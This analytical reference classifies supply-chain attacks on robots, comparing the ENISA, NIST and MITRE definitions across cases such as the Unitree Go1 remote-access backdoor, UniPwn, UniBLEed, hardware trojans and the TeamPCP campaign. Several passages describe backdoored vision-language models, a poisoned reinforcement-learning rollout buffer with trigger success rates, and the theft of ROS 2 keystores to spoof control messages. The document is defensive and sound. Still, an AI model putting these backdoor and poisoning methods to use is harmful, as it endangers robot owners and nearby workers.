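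ENISA (2026) kept these types under the heading "Supply chain attacks" in the final version, published in March. A blogger who covers package management approved of the grouping in *Reviewing ENISA's Package Manager Advisory* (2026). The grouping suits the advisory's readers, who are developers deciding what to install, because installing a malicious package causes them the same problem whether an attacker altered a good package or wrote a bad one.

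The advisory's other main category is packages with inherent vulnerabilities, but Leguesse and Gavrila allow that malicious actors may have introduced some of those vulnerabilities on purpose. Anyone who calls a case a supply-chain attack "according to ENISA" should therefore give the year of the document. The 24 incidents behind the published percentages were selected using the 2021 test, so adding cases that only the newer advice covers would make any comparison with them meaningless.

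### Wider definitions

Other official definitions range from narrow to very wide, even within the US government. In April 2021, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards agency NIST published joint guidance on software supply-chain attacks (Security Magazine, *CISA and NIST release new interagency resource*, 2021). Their definition is close to ENISA's. SecurityWeek reports that it requires attackers to compromise a vendor's environment and tamper with its software before it reaches customers, so that they can get into the customers' systems.

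The definition of *supply chain attack* in NIST's online glossary is much wider. It comes from the 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009, a glossary for US national security systems, and covers any incident in which an adversary takes advantage of weaknesses in the target's "product or service supply network". That network can be internal, such as a company's own logistics department, and the attack can come at any point in a system's life. The definition also includes gaining the ability to access or disrupt a system in the future, so a backdoor in a robot's motor drive could count before anyone uses it.

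The current entry doesn't mention implants, which are components or code that someone has secretly added to a product. NIST's *SCRM* entry, on supply-chain risk management, still uses the older wording, which refers to attacks using "implants or other vulnerabilities inserted prior to installation". That wording seems to leave out Centreon, because a programming mistake isn't "inserted" in the usual sense. Under the newer wording, though, one could argue that a flawed product is a vulnerability in the buyer's supply network.

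*Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, takes a third approach. It covers manipulating a product, or the way it is delivered, before the final consumer receives it, if the purpose is to compromise data or a system. Examples include tampering with source code, infecting devices at the factory, selling counterfeits to legitimate distributors and intercepting shipments. An attacker who alters cameras on their way to a warehouse would qualify, even without accessing the camera maker's computers.

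MITRE applies this definition broadly. Its real-world examples include two malicious programs that spread through pirated software, where it is hard to identify a supplier. Its more detailed entry on software dependencies in MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise*, revised on November 3, 2026, covers look-alike package names and now also text files that give instructions to AI coding agents. If a file of plain instructions can count as a manipulated product, a file of model weights probably can too, although MITRE also has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI.

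MITRE's definition is stricter than ENISA's list in one respect, though, because it requires someone to have manipulated the product. It therefore excludes Accellion and Centreon, where attackers exploited accidental flaws after delivery.

Robot-security researchers often use the term even more broadly. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by large language models, describes a "model supply-chain attack" as tampering with any component in a model's life cycle, including saved copies of the model, adapters, and the scripts that connect the model to the robot. It also lists weaknesses that put robots at risk, such as hosting sites that cannot guarantee where a model came from, and badly labelled training data, which may result from poor work rather than an attack.

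Huang and colleagues treat backdoors planted during training as a separate category from supply-chain attacks. A poisoned model offered for download can belong to both, because the backdoor enters the model during training and reaches the robot through the download. An analyst counting cases has to choose one category for such a model or accept that it will appear twice.

Not every supply-chain risk is an attack. *Contrasting global approaches for identifying and managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains* reproduces a CISA task force's list of nine categories of supply-chain threat, which includes legal risks and natural disasters as well as counterfeit parts and malicious insiders. A flood at a chip factory, for example, could leave the warehouse without spare robots, which would be a supply-chain problem but not an attack.

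### Why the narrow definition is useful

Nearly every organisation buys its software from someone else. If exploiting any flaw in a bought product counted as a supply-chain attack, most intrusions would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of intrusion from another. The counts would also depend heavily on how analysts treat repeated, low-effort attempts. If one attacker uploads 100 look-alike packages and nobody installs them, analysts using a wide definition could count one incident, 100 or none.

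The narrow definition also separates cases that need different responses. Centreon's victims were exposed because they were running old versions, so the usual advice to update quickly would have helped them. The same advice would have harmed SolarWinds's customers, who got the malware by installing an update.

Responsibility is also clearer. When both the supplier and the customer were attacked, the supplier has to explain how the attacker got in, and the customer has to find out what the attacker did next. If someone only used the supplier's name on a fake package, the supplier may have nothing to investigate on its own systems.

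### Why robot owners need a wider one

A compromised robot arm that hits a warehouse worker does the same harm whether a criminal broke into the integrator, the integrator planted a backdoor itself, or a stranger uploaded the model under a false name. ENISA's test counts only the first case as a supply-chain attack, provided the integrator supplies the warehouse directly.

That gap is largest when the supplier is the attacker. A supplier that misuses its own product has not suffered an attack, so the first of the two attacks ENISA requires is missing. ENISA's recommendations still cover this possibility. The agency advises customers to get assurance from suppliers that they have not knowingly included hidden features or backdoors, and it warns that common certifications and standard security tests cannot find every undocumented way into a hardware component. A buyer that guards only against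 cases that pass the two-attack test therefore ignores some of ENISA's advice.

The narrow test also depends on facts that customers rarely have, such as how the attackers got into the supplier, which was unknown in most of ENISA's 24 incidents. A robot owner who applied the test strictly would have to wait for the supplier's investigation before deciding whether the incident was a supply-chain attack, and the supplier may never publish its findings.

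The narrow definition works better for statistics and for comparing cases with ENISA's 24 cases. A wide one is better for deciding what to protect against, because a warehouse needs to guard against a malicious supplier whether or not an agency would count the case. Problems arise mainly when people use "supply-chain attack" for both purposes without saying which definition they mean.

### Recording origin and use

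The following procedure is this reference's own and does not come from ENISA, NIST or MITRE. The analyst first writes down where the compromise originated and how it was used, then decides whether the case is a supply-chain attack.

1. Pick one supplier and one customer. If the chain is longer, repeat the procedure for each link.
2. Record the origin: a break-in at the supplier, the supplier itself, an attacker posing as a supplier, an unintended flaw, or unknown.
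3. Record the use against a customer: yes, only demonstrated by researchers, no known case, or unknown.
4. Find the pair in the grid, and name the definition when using the term "supply-chain attack".

Some cases need a rule to settle their origin. If an employee plants a backdoor against the employer's wishes, that counts as a break-in, because the supplier is a victim too. If the managers ordered it, the origin is the supplier itself. Deceiving a supplier's staff or slipping something past its checks also counts as a break-in, which covers the driver that Microsoft signed. If an attacker uses an accidental flaw to break into the supplier's server, the origin of what the customer receives is the break-in, not the flaw.

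"No known case" means that people have studied the compromise and reported no attack that used it, while "unknown" means that nobody has looked or that the evidence is inconclusive. The Xcode project belongs under "unknown" because ENISA could not tell whether it had reached anyone.

The grid shows which definitions cover each pair. "ENISA" means the 2021 test, "ATT&CK" means MITRE's general entry, and "NIST" means the current glossary entry on supply-chain attacks. Names in italics are the six example cases.

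| Origin | Used against a customer | Only demonstrated by researchers | No known case | Unknown use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the supplier | ENISA, ATT&CK, NIST: *SolarWinds* | None | ATT&CK, NIST | ATT&CK, NIST; ENISA undecided |
| The supplier itself | ATT&CK, NIST: *hidden stop command* | ATT&CK, NIST, if meant for misuse | ATT&CK, NIST, if meant for misuse | ATT&CK, NIST, if meant for misuse |
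| Attacker posing as a supplier | ATT&CK, NIST | None: *TrojanRobot* | ATT&CK, NIST | ATT&CK, NIST |
| Unintended flaw | NIST, arguably: *Centreon* | None | None | Undecided |
| Unknown | ATT&CK, NIST, if someone planted it; ENISA undecided: *Unimax* | Undecided | Undecided: *Xiongmai* | Undecided |

In the column for researchers' demonstrations, the "none" entries for break-ins and impostors apply only if the researchers played the attacker. If a real attacker planted the compromise and researchers only showed that it works, the analyst should use the "no known case" column.

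**SolarWinds** is the simple case. Attackers broke into the company and used its software against its customers, so every definition covers it.

**The hidden stop command** is a hypothetical backdoor that the supplier, a robot maker, builds into its machines and uses to stop all 40 robots during a dispute over an unpaid bill. The wording of ATT&CK and the NIST glossary allows the robot maker to count as the adversary, so both can cover this case. ENISA's test does not cover it, because nobody attacked the robot maker.

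The result changes if the motor-drive vendor added the command and hid it from the robot maker. The robot maker is then an attacked supplier and its robots are the means of attacking the warehouse, so the case passes ENISA's test. The test therefore excludes a malicious supplier only when it deals with the victim directly or when every firm in between knew what it had done.

A supplier's hidden access is harder to classify when there is no evidence that anyone has used it. A secret login may be a tool for spying on customers or an undocumented shortcut for repair technicians. ATT&CK's definition requires the purpose of compromising a system, and the NIST glossary's requires an adversary. This problem arises with the Unitree Go1, a robot dog sold with remote access that its owners had not been told about.

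**TrojanRobot** is an experiment in which researchers put a backdoored vision-language model into a robot's software. Huang and colleagues include it among model supply-chain attacks, which is reasonable as a description of the method. But the researchers were the only attackers, so it is not an incident, and adding it to a count of attacks would make the threat look more common than the evidence shows. If a criminal published a similar model under a trusted developer's name and it moved a customer's robot, the case would stay in the same row but move to the "used against a customer" column. ATT&CK and NIST would then cover it. ENISA's 2021 test would still exclude it, although ENISA's newer advice counts similar tricks with software packages as supply-chain attacks.

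Centreon belongs in the category for unintended flaws that attackers exploited. Accellion does too, unless evidence emerges that the attackers broke into the company's own systems. ATT&CK's supply-chain entry covers neither case, and the NIST glossary covers them only if read broadly.

The spyware in the **Unimax** case has a known use, but its origin is unknown. Spyware doesn't get into a phone by accident, so the two wider definitions apply no matter who put it there. Whether ENISA's definition applies depends on what Unimax knew.

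**Xiongmai** is the least certain of the six cases. The researcher called the flaw a backdoor, but ENISA discussed it alongside unintentional errors and knew of no attack that used it. An analyst should record the origin as unknown unless there is evidence of who created the access and why. The origin of the undocumented camera password at the warehouse would also be recorded as unknown until the vendor produced its records.

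Each entry needs a date and a source, because later evidence can change how a case is classified. One confirmed victim would move Xiongmai into the "used against a customer" column. Proof that the company deliberately added the access would move the case up to the row for the supplier itself. ENISA's 2021 test would then exclude the case, even if attackers had used the access on thousands of cameras, unless they had broken into Xiongmai or a firm that resold its products.

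## Classifying backdoors from component vendors

A compromise built into a robot is there before the owner first switches it on, so the owner has no break-in to look for. In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported one in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. The robot came with an undocumented remote-access service. Unitree sold the robot, but another company made the service, just as another company might make a robot's camera or motor drive.

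### The remote-access service in the Unitree Go1

The Chinese company Zhexi developed the service, CloudSail, for controlling equipment that is hard to reach from outside. A small program started with the robot and, once it found an internet connection, opened a tunnel, a private link that lets someone elsewhere reach the robot. Because the robot makes the connection from the inside, a firewall that only blocks incoming traffic does not stop it. AHA!, a group that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in its advisory *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that anyone with the right access key could take complete control of the robot and then use it to get into the surrounding network. Unitree did not let owners opt in or out of the service.

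Makris and Finisterre recovered a working key. According to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*, it let them see every connected robot and its internet address, open its control page without a password and watch live through its cameras. To take over the onboard computer, they also needed its login, but Unitree had shipped the robots with a standard one that many owners may never have changed.

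SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* cites the researchers' count of 1,919 devices that had connected to the service at some point, only two of which were still active. Most of the connections came from Chinese addresses, but CyberInsider also reports connections from MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. An attacker with the key could have reached two robots in March 2025 and many more in earlier years, though probably never all 1,919 at once.

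Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) calls the Unitree backdoor a critical vulnerability, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) rates it medium, at 6.6 out of 10. The score is fairly low because an attacker needs a secret key. It measures how hard the access is to abuse and how much damage would follow, so it doesn't address whether Unitree should have installed the service.

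### Evidence of Unitree's intent

In its reply, which appears in full in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree calls the problem a vulnerability and denies that it was a backdoor. The company argues that a backdoor requires concealment and intent. It says it hid nothing, because anyone who logs in to the robot can see the service's files. It also says the service was meant to demonstrate remote control to customers, and it points to a user agreement on its website that mentions the risks.

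The point about concealment is weak because an owner who could find a file would not necessarily know what it did, and the program started whether or not the owner had seen the agreement. If a backdoor is access that the owner does not know about, the Go1 had one, regardless of Unitree's intent.

Unitree's explanation of the purpose is harder to dismiss. The researchers found the remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page, as one would expect if the company had planned to sell remote control and then lost interest. They also considered that the payment page might be an excuse prepared in case someone noticed. CyberInsider takes the automatic start as a sign of deliberate design. Nobody disputes that the design was deliberate, since Unitree itself gives a launch date of October 19, 2021. But a company would want the program to start by itself whether it planned to sell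 a service or to spy.

Makris told Axios that the pair could not say whether Unitree had intended surveillance or whether the cause was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, the US congressman who chaired the House China committee, told Axios that the breach was intentional. Axios quotes no evidence from him beyond the researchers' findings, so an analyst should record his claim as an allegation.

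Unitree's later conduct is weak evidence either way. AHA!'s timeline begins with a message to Unitree on Twitter in December 2023 about a suspected backdoor, almost 16 months before the full disclosure. A company might ignore such a message because it had something to hide or because it didn't read its Twitter messages. Unitree acted within days once the researchers had published proof. It says it changed the key on March 24, 2025 and shut the service down on March 29. Better evidence would be the design documents from 2021, a list of who held the key, and Zhexi's records of which robots those people opened, but nobody has published any of these.

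### The four columns for the Go1

Unitree put the service on the robot, so there is no known attack on a supplier to enter in the first two columns. In its reply, however, Unitree writes that "hackers" illegally obtained the key, which the cloud provider stored and managed, and used it to change data and programs on users' machines and to watch their video. If those hackers were criminals, Unitree's account describes an attack on a supplier and then on its customers, which meets ENISA's test for a supply-chain attack.

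The table below is this reference's own classification and keeps the two versions apart.

| Part of the scheme | On the public evidence | If criminals stole the key and used it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique against supplier | None known | Unknown |
| Supplier asset | None known | Configurations (the access key) |
| Technique against customer | None known outside the researchers' tests | Trusted relationship |
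| Customer asset | None known | Data (video), software |
| Origin | The supplier itself | Break-in at the supplier |
| Use | Only demonstrated by researchers | Yes |

The middle column is the better choice for now. Unitree names no victim and gives no date for any attack. Its description closely matches the tests that Axios reports Makris and Finisterre ran on each other's robots. OpenCVE does not list the flaw as known to have been exploited. Still, the service ran for almost three and a half years, and an owner might not have noticed an intruder who only watched through a camera. The entry should include a note that connection records from Zhexi or Unitree could change it.

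Under the middle column's version of events, ENISA's 2021 test excludes the case. MITRE's ATT&CK entry and the NIST glossary cover it only if Unitree meant to misuse the access. The uncertainty about intent therefore affects the label, but owners had to disable the program and check their networks for intruders either way. AHA! recommended removing the service even after Unitree had cancelled the key, because a new key would have reopened the tunnel.

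### UniPwn

Six months later, on September 20, 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in newer Unitree robots that they had found with Konstantin Severov. Owners set up these robots' Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. All the robots protected that connection with the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who had extracted the keys from one robot could pass as the owner of another. Because the software handled the Wi-Fi name and password unsafely, an attacker could then insert commands in them, which the robot ran with full privileges.

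IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. They share firmware, which *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, traces to a single codebase called MIT Cheetah. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reports that the tested versions run from 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 on the Go2 and from 1.30 to 1.4.4 on the G1, and that every robot of the four models with current firmware was exposed at the time.

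The researchers called UniPwn wormable, meaning that one infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. That follows from how the flaws work, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. The official record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists a proof of concept and marks the attack as not automatable, perhaps because someone has to bring the first device within range. The risk of spread is credible enough to plan for, especially where 40 robots share a building, but an analyst should record it as a prediction.

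It is unclear how many robots are still exposed. Unitree told the researchers in July 2025 that a fix might take years, then announced on September 29 that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked the updates available on October 7 and found they did not solve the problem. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) included an image from YouTuber Benn Jordan's investigation in which a robot dog ran commands through its Wi-Fi password field. This could mean the flaw survived, or only that Jordan's robot had old firmware.

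Makris asked whether Unitree was adding such vulnerabilities on purpose or just developing sloppily, and told IEEE Spectrum that "Both answers are equally bad." That is nearly true for the owner's safety, but the two are classified differently, and carelessness is more likely here. Forgetting to check what a user types into a form is a very common programming mistake. UniPwn also works for any stranger nearby but not from far away, so it would be an odd choice for a manufacturer that wanted secret access to robots overseas. The flaw could still be deliberate and disguised as a mistake, so its origin is best recorded as a presumed unintended flaw.

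### UniBLEed

On August 27, 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, two separate ways to gain full control of the computer that runs the movements of the G1 EDU, the version of Unitree's humanoid for research and teaching. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains both. With CVE-2026-76639, an attacker on the robot's network could make its chatbot service save a file where another program would run it. The attack using CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth.

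The Bluetooth attack relied on Unitree's cloud service. A stranger near the robot could obtain its secret key in encrypted form, which only Unitree could decrypt. But the cloud service decrypted the key for anyone with an ordinary account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could reach the Wi-Fi settings, where a programming error allowed the takeover.

VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware version 1.5.2 and earlier as affected. Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and The Hacker News found no confirmation that other models were vulnerable, so Paganini (2026) goes further than the evidence in writing, in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, that the attack gives access to any G1 within Bluetooth range. Laflamme went beyond the published UniPwn demonstration by showing the attack pass from one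 robot to another, though with only two robots in one room.

According to Laflamme, an attacker could spy through the cameras, put a backdoor in the onboard AI models or disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Full control of the movement computer makes all of these plausible, but Paganini does not report that Laflamme carried any of them out.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before the flaws became public. This stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, but someone who already had a robot's key could still attack over Bluetooth. On September 1, Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the rest. Laflamme has not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

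### Why neither flaw is a supply-chain attack

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | To be within Bluetooth range | Access to the robot's network, or Bluetooth range and the robot's key |
| Result | Full control | Full control of the movement computer |
| Affected | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 |
| Fix | Promised in September 2025, missing from the October updates, not confirmed since | Cloud fixed in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the rest |
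| Origin | Unintended flaw, presumed | Unintended flaw, presumed |
| Use | Only demonstrated by researchers | Only demonstrated by researchers |

Neither case involves a known attack on Unitree or any of its customers, so neither meets either half of ENISA's test. The facts that would change the result are different for each case.

If a criminal had used UniPwn on a robot in the warehouse, the case would still fail the test, for the same reason the Centreon case does. It would pass only if someone had also attacked Unitree, for example by breaking into the company's systems and adding the flaw to its firmware.

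UniBLEed might have qualified as a supply-chain attack if it had been used against even one real victim before July 2026. An attacker using the Bluetooth route had to exploit a flaw in Unitree's cloud to get the robot's key before taking over the customer's robot, so there would have been one attack on the supplier and another on the customer. The row would list "exploiting software vulnerability" as the technique and "configurations" as the asset for Unitree, and "malware infection" as the technique for the customer. The customer's asset would depend on what the attacker did next. An attack through the network route alone (CVE-2026-76639) would not qualify, because it doesn't involve Unitree's systems.

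A vendor's intentions can also change after it learns of a flaw. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) described two other flaws in the Go2 and expected one of them to remain in the EDU version because of what customers use that version for. Researchers buy it partly to program it themselves, so they may want this openness. The flaw was originally unintended, but once Unitree confirmed it in November 2025, leaving it there was a choice. An analyst should therefore record when the vendor learned of a flaw and what it did next.

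On that measure, the evidence about Unitree is mixed. Laflamme found its security staff prompt and respectful, and the company opened an official channel for reporting flaws in November 2025. But Makris reported another flaw through AHA! in February 2026 without telling Unitree first, and AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) gives the company's past hostility as the reason. Unitree's cooperation is some evidence against malice in the newer cases, but very weak evidence about what it wanted from the Go1 in 2021.

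### Malicious circuits in cameras and motor controllers

Everything Unitree's critics found was software, which an owner can at least copy and examine. A malicious circuit is part of the chip, so deleting files or installing new firmware doesn't remove it.

In a camera, such a circuit could sit between the image sensor and the output. It would pass every picture through unchanged until it detected its trigger, perhaps a certain pattern of light, and then repeat an old picture for a few seconds. The robot would keep driving through an aisle that looked empty. A small circuit probably could not recognise a person and remove only that person from the picture, because this takes far more computing. It could more easily let in malicious software that does so.

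In a motor controller, the simplest target is the reading of the joint's position. The controller compares the angle it wants with the angle the sensor reports, and drives the motor in proportion to the difference:

```
motor effort = gain x (target angle - reported angle)

true 30, target 30, reported 30  -->  difference 0: the arm holds still
true 30, target 30, reported 25  -->  difference 5: the motor keeps pushing
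true 35, target 30, reported 30  -->  difference 0: the arm stops 5 degrees too far
```

A circuit that subtracts five degrees from each reading makes the arm move five degrees too far, even though the AI model, the route planner and the controller all work correctly. The robot's records would show the arm in the correct position. To detect the error, the robot would need a second position sensor that does not depend on the same chip, or a camera pointed at the arm.

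*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*, from 2016, describes a processor that a team led from the University of Michigan manufactured with a tiny malicious circuit inside. The circuit collected a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switched. When a program made the wire switch often enough in a short time, the charge flipped a single stored bit and gave that program full control of the processor. Ordinary test programs did not trigger the circuit.

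The Michigan experiment used a general-purpose processor on a test chip, with no robot attached. The researchers controlled the chip's design, so they did not have to sneak the circuit past anyone. Designing the circuit may be easy for a specialist, but an attacker must also get it into a vendor's design or factory, keep it hidden through the vendor's tests and make sure that the altered chips reach the intended robots. The experiment is good evidence that the circuit can work, but weak evidence that an attacker could complete those other steps. The survey by Feng and colleagues describes malicious circuits as a danger to robots and explains what an attacker could do, but its claim about robots remains an assertion until someone uses such a circuit to make a robot move.

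There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious circuit in a commercial robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 8 of the 1,134 assessed records in a new database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software required an attacker to touch the machine. This doesn't show that hardware is unimportant, because the figure measures how attackers reach weaknesses, not how many malicious circuits exist, and someone could trigger such a circuit from a distance. Like ENISA's 24 incidents, the records also include only what people have found and disclosed.

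If investigators found a backdoor circuit in a chip that someone had altered at the factory, ENISA's scheme would classify the attack technique used on the supplier as "physical attack or modification" and the supplier's asset as "hardware". The techniques used on the customer would be a trusted relationship, because the customer installed the part in good faith, and physical modification. The customer's asset is harder to classify because ENISA's list has no entry for a robot's movements or the safety of people near it.

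### The warehouse's cameras under three origins

The warehouse's cameras all accept the same undocumented password. If the warehouse's network records show that someone used it to copy video of the aisles, the entry for use against a customer is "yes", but the origin is still undetermined.

| What happened | Supplier and customer | Technique against supplier | Supplier asset | Technique against customer | Customer asset | Origin | ENISA's 2021 test |
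|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder added the password at the camera maker | Camera maker, warehouse | Unknown | Code | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Data | Break-in at the supplier | Passes |
| The camera maker added it to spy on users | Camera maker, robot maker | None | None | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Software | The supplier itself | Fails |
| The same, one link further on | Robot maker, warehouse | Malware infection | Pre-existing software | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Data | Break-in at the supplier | Passes |
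| An engineer forgot to remove it, and a stranger found it | Camera maker, warehouse | None | None | No matching entry | Data | Unintended flaw | Fails |

The camera maker's own wrongdoing takes two rows because the company deceived the robot maker, as the motor-drive vendor did with the hidden stop command. "Malware infection" fits a hidden password only loosely, but ENISA's customer-side definition of the term includes backdoors, and its supplier-side list has no closer category.

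The investigator should first test an unopened camera from the same batch. If it rejects the password, someone probably changed the other cameras after they left the factory, and none of the rows above applies. This check matters most for devices that accept firmware from anyone. AHA! found that Unitree's robots can't verify that firmware comes from the company, so altered firmware on such a robot would not prove that the manufacturer wrote it.

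If the unopened camera accepts the password too, the investigator needs the camera maker's source code and its record of changes. A password in the finished firmware but not in the source code suggests that someone tampered with the build, as the attackers did at SolarWinds. If the password is in the source code, the record should show whose account added it and when. If the account belongs to an engineer who was on holiday at the time, and there are traces of an intruder on the maker's network, that would point to a break-in.

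If the maker left the password in by mistake, there is usually evidence of the mistake. For example, the factory's test program may log in with the password, or an old task list may include a reminder to remove it before release. The camera maker has a reason to prefer this explanation and keeps most of the records, so the evidence is more convincing if it dates from before the discovery and someone outside the company, such as a testing contractor, has a copy.

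To show that the company acted deliberately, the investigator would need evidence that neither an intruder nor a forgetful engineer would leave, such as a manager's written instruction or a contract to supply the video to someone else. Logins from the camera maker's own network would raise suspicion but would not be enough, because an intruder or an employee acting alone could have made them, and both cases count as break-ins. Even proof that an engineer added the password for testing would not fully clear the company, because managers could have learned of it later and used it to watch the warehouse. In that case the supplier carried out the attack, even though the password began as a mistake.

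## Classifying attacks through software packages, updates and cloud services

The warehouse's cameras arrived with their undocumented password, so an investigator could look for it in an unopened camera from the same batch. Checking an unopened unit doesn't help with software that reaches a robot later. The robot maker adds packages, sends updates and runs a cloud service for as long as the robot is in use. An attacker who gets into any of these can compromise a robot that was clean when the warehouse bought it.

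### A tampered ROS 2 security package

Engineers set up ROS 2's optional security features with a group of tools called SROS 2. Once these features are on, each program must prove its identity with a certificate before it can read or send messages. A folder called the keystore holds the certificates and their private keys. The official ROS guide, *Understanding the security keystore*, warns engineers to protect the main private key, because anyone who has it can create identities that the robot will accept.

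Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, built a tampered copy of the package that contains the tools for creating keystores. The commands looked the same as before, but when an engineer created a keystore, the package also sent the keystore's contents to the attacker. The attacker didn't have to break any encryption, because the stolen keys were valid.

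The researchers tried this on a QCar2, a self-driving research vehicle from Quanser, as it followed a route with four stop signs. Before the theft, the attacker's computer could not see any of the car's protected channels. Afterwards, it could see all of them and send its own messages, more often than the car's own programs did.

| False message | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Throttle at zero | Braked and stayed still on a clear path |
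| Full throttle | Accelerated suddenly and crashed at high speed |
| Fixed steering angle | Turned abruptly and left its route |
| Stop sign 0.6 metres away | Stopped too early |
| Stop sign 5 metres away, when it was much closer | Failed to stop |

This is good evidence that the security features of ROS 2 don't protect a robot from someone who holds its keys. It is weaker evidence about the supply chain, because the researchers assumed that a malicious distributor had already persuaded the victim to install the package. The car also had no general internet access, so they put the computer that received the keys on the car's private network. A real attacker would need access to that network, or a victim who created the keystore on a machine with an internet connection. The researchers ran each kind of trial only once, so the results don't give a success rate.

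The case belongs under "attacker posing as a supplier" if the distributor passes the package off as the official one. Its use is classed as "only demonstrated by researchers". Even if a criminal had carried out the attack, ENISA's 2021 test would exclude it, as it would the look-alike packages.

An attack on the official source is plausible and could pass the test. Sakib and colleagues recount that in 2019 Open Robotics reported a break-in at the ROS build farm, the servers that turn source code into ready-to-install packages. The attackers used a flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates such work, and Open Robotics had to replace its signing key urgently. Here, the supplier's half of the table contains "exploiting software vulnerability" and "processes". The customer's half stays empty unless someone finds an altered package that reached a user, so the case meets only half of the test.

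Deleting a tampered package would not end an attack of this kind, because stolen keys could keep working. According to ROS, the keystore's main certificate is valid for ten years. The owner also has to create a new keystore on a clean machine and replace the old one on every robot that used it.

### Backdoors in training software

A tampered package can also affect a robot without being installed on it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try actions and rewarding the ones that work. During training, a component called the rollout buffer stores the model's observations, actions and rewards. Developers usually take this component from a library and rarely read its code.

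Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, replaced the buffer with a version that altered the stored observations and rewards when it detected a trigger in the image. The model then learned the attacker's behaviour along with its normal task. Retraining from scratch does not remove such a backdoor, because the same component puts it back each time. (The researchers also tested a second method, which changes a finished model's weights.)

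They tested the tampered buffer on six Atari video games. When the trigger was visible, the models chose the attacker's action 97 to 100 percent of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23 to 31 percent of the time in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. Without the trigger, the models kept 76 to 100 percent of their normal performance. The lowest figure was for Seaquest, where a buyer might well notice the drop.

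Vyas and colleagues describe the method as completely robust against defences that retrain the model. That holds only while the defender keeps using the tampered component, because installing a clean copy and retraining from scratch would remove the backdoor. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in simple games, but it involved no robot and no real compromise of a software library.

If an attacker broke into such a library and the warehouse's integrator trained a model with it, the case would need two rows. The following classification is this reference's own.

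| Supplier and customer | Technique against supplier | Supplier asset | Technique against customer | Customer asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library author, integrator | Unknown | Code | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Software |
| Integrator, warehouse | Malware infection | Software libraries | Trusted relationship | Software |

The same file is "code" for its author and a "software library" for the integrator who installed it. ENISA's 24 incidents include no "software library" entries, but these are likely to be common in robot cases.

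### TeamPCP

In March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP carried out a far-reaching attack on development tools, starting with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the whole campaign to one stolen credential that nobody had cancelled, which gave access to Trivy's automated build system. The attackers used this access to distribute malware that stole more credentials.

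The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) lists the affected components as of March 27:

- Trivy itself, its Docker images and two add-ons that run it automatically
- LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting software to language models
- four tools from the security company Checkmarx
- a Python package from the communications company Telnyx
- packages from five publishers on npm, the site for JavaScript code

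These were real products that attackers had altered, unlike the look-alike packages that ENISA excluded in 2021. The attacks also had victims, including the European Commission. Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says* quotes the EU's computer emergency team, which concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission had received the altered version through its normal software updates. The first intrusion happened on March 19, the day Trivy was compromised, and the attackers sought the kind of cloud credentials that the malware was built to steal.

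| Part of the scheme | Aqua Security and the European Commission |
|---|---|
| Technique against supplier | Exploiting configuration vulnerability, presumed |
| Supplier asset | Processes, code |
| Technique against customer | Trusted relationship, malware infection |
| Customer asset | Personal data (credentials), data |
| Origin | Break-in at the supplier |
| Use | Yes |

The first entry is a judgement, because the scheme has no category for stolen credentials and leaving a compromised credential active is closest to a set-up error. An analyst recording how the attackers stole the credential would write "Unknown".

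None of these reports names a robot maker among the victims. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, names the AI company Mercor as the first confirmed victim, followed by the Commission, and cites the security firm Mandiant's count of more than 1,000 affected online software environments. Most of those environments have not been publicly identified, and the Singapore list covers components rather than victims. The unidentified victims could include a robot maker, so the entry for robots should be "unknown" rather than "no".

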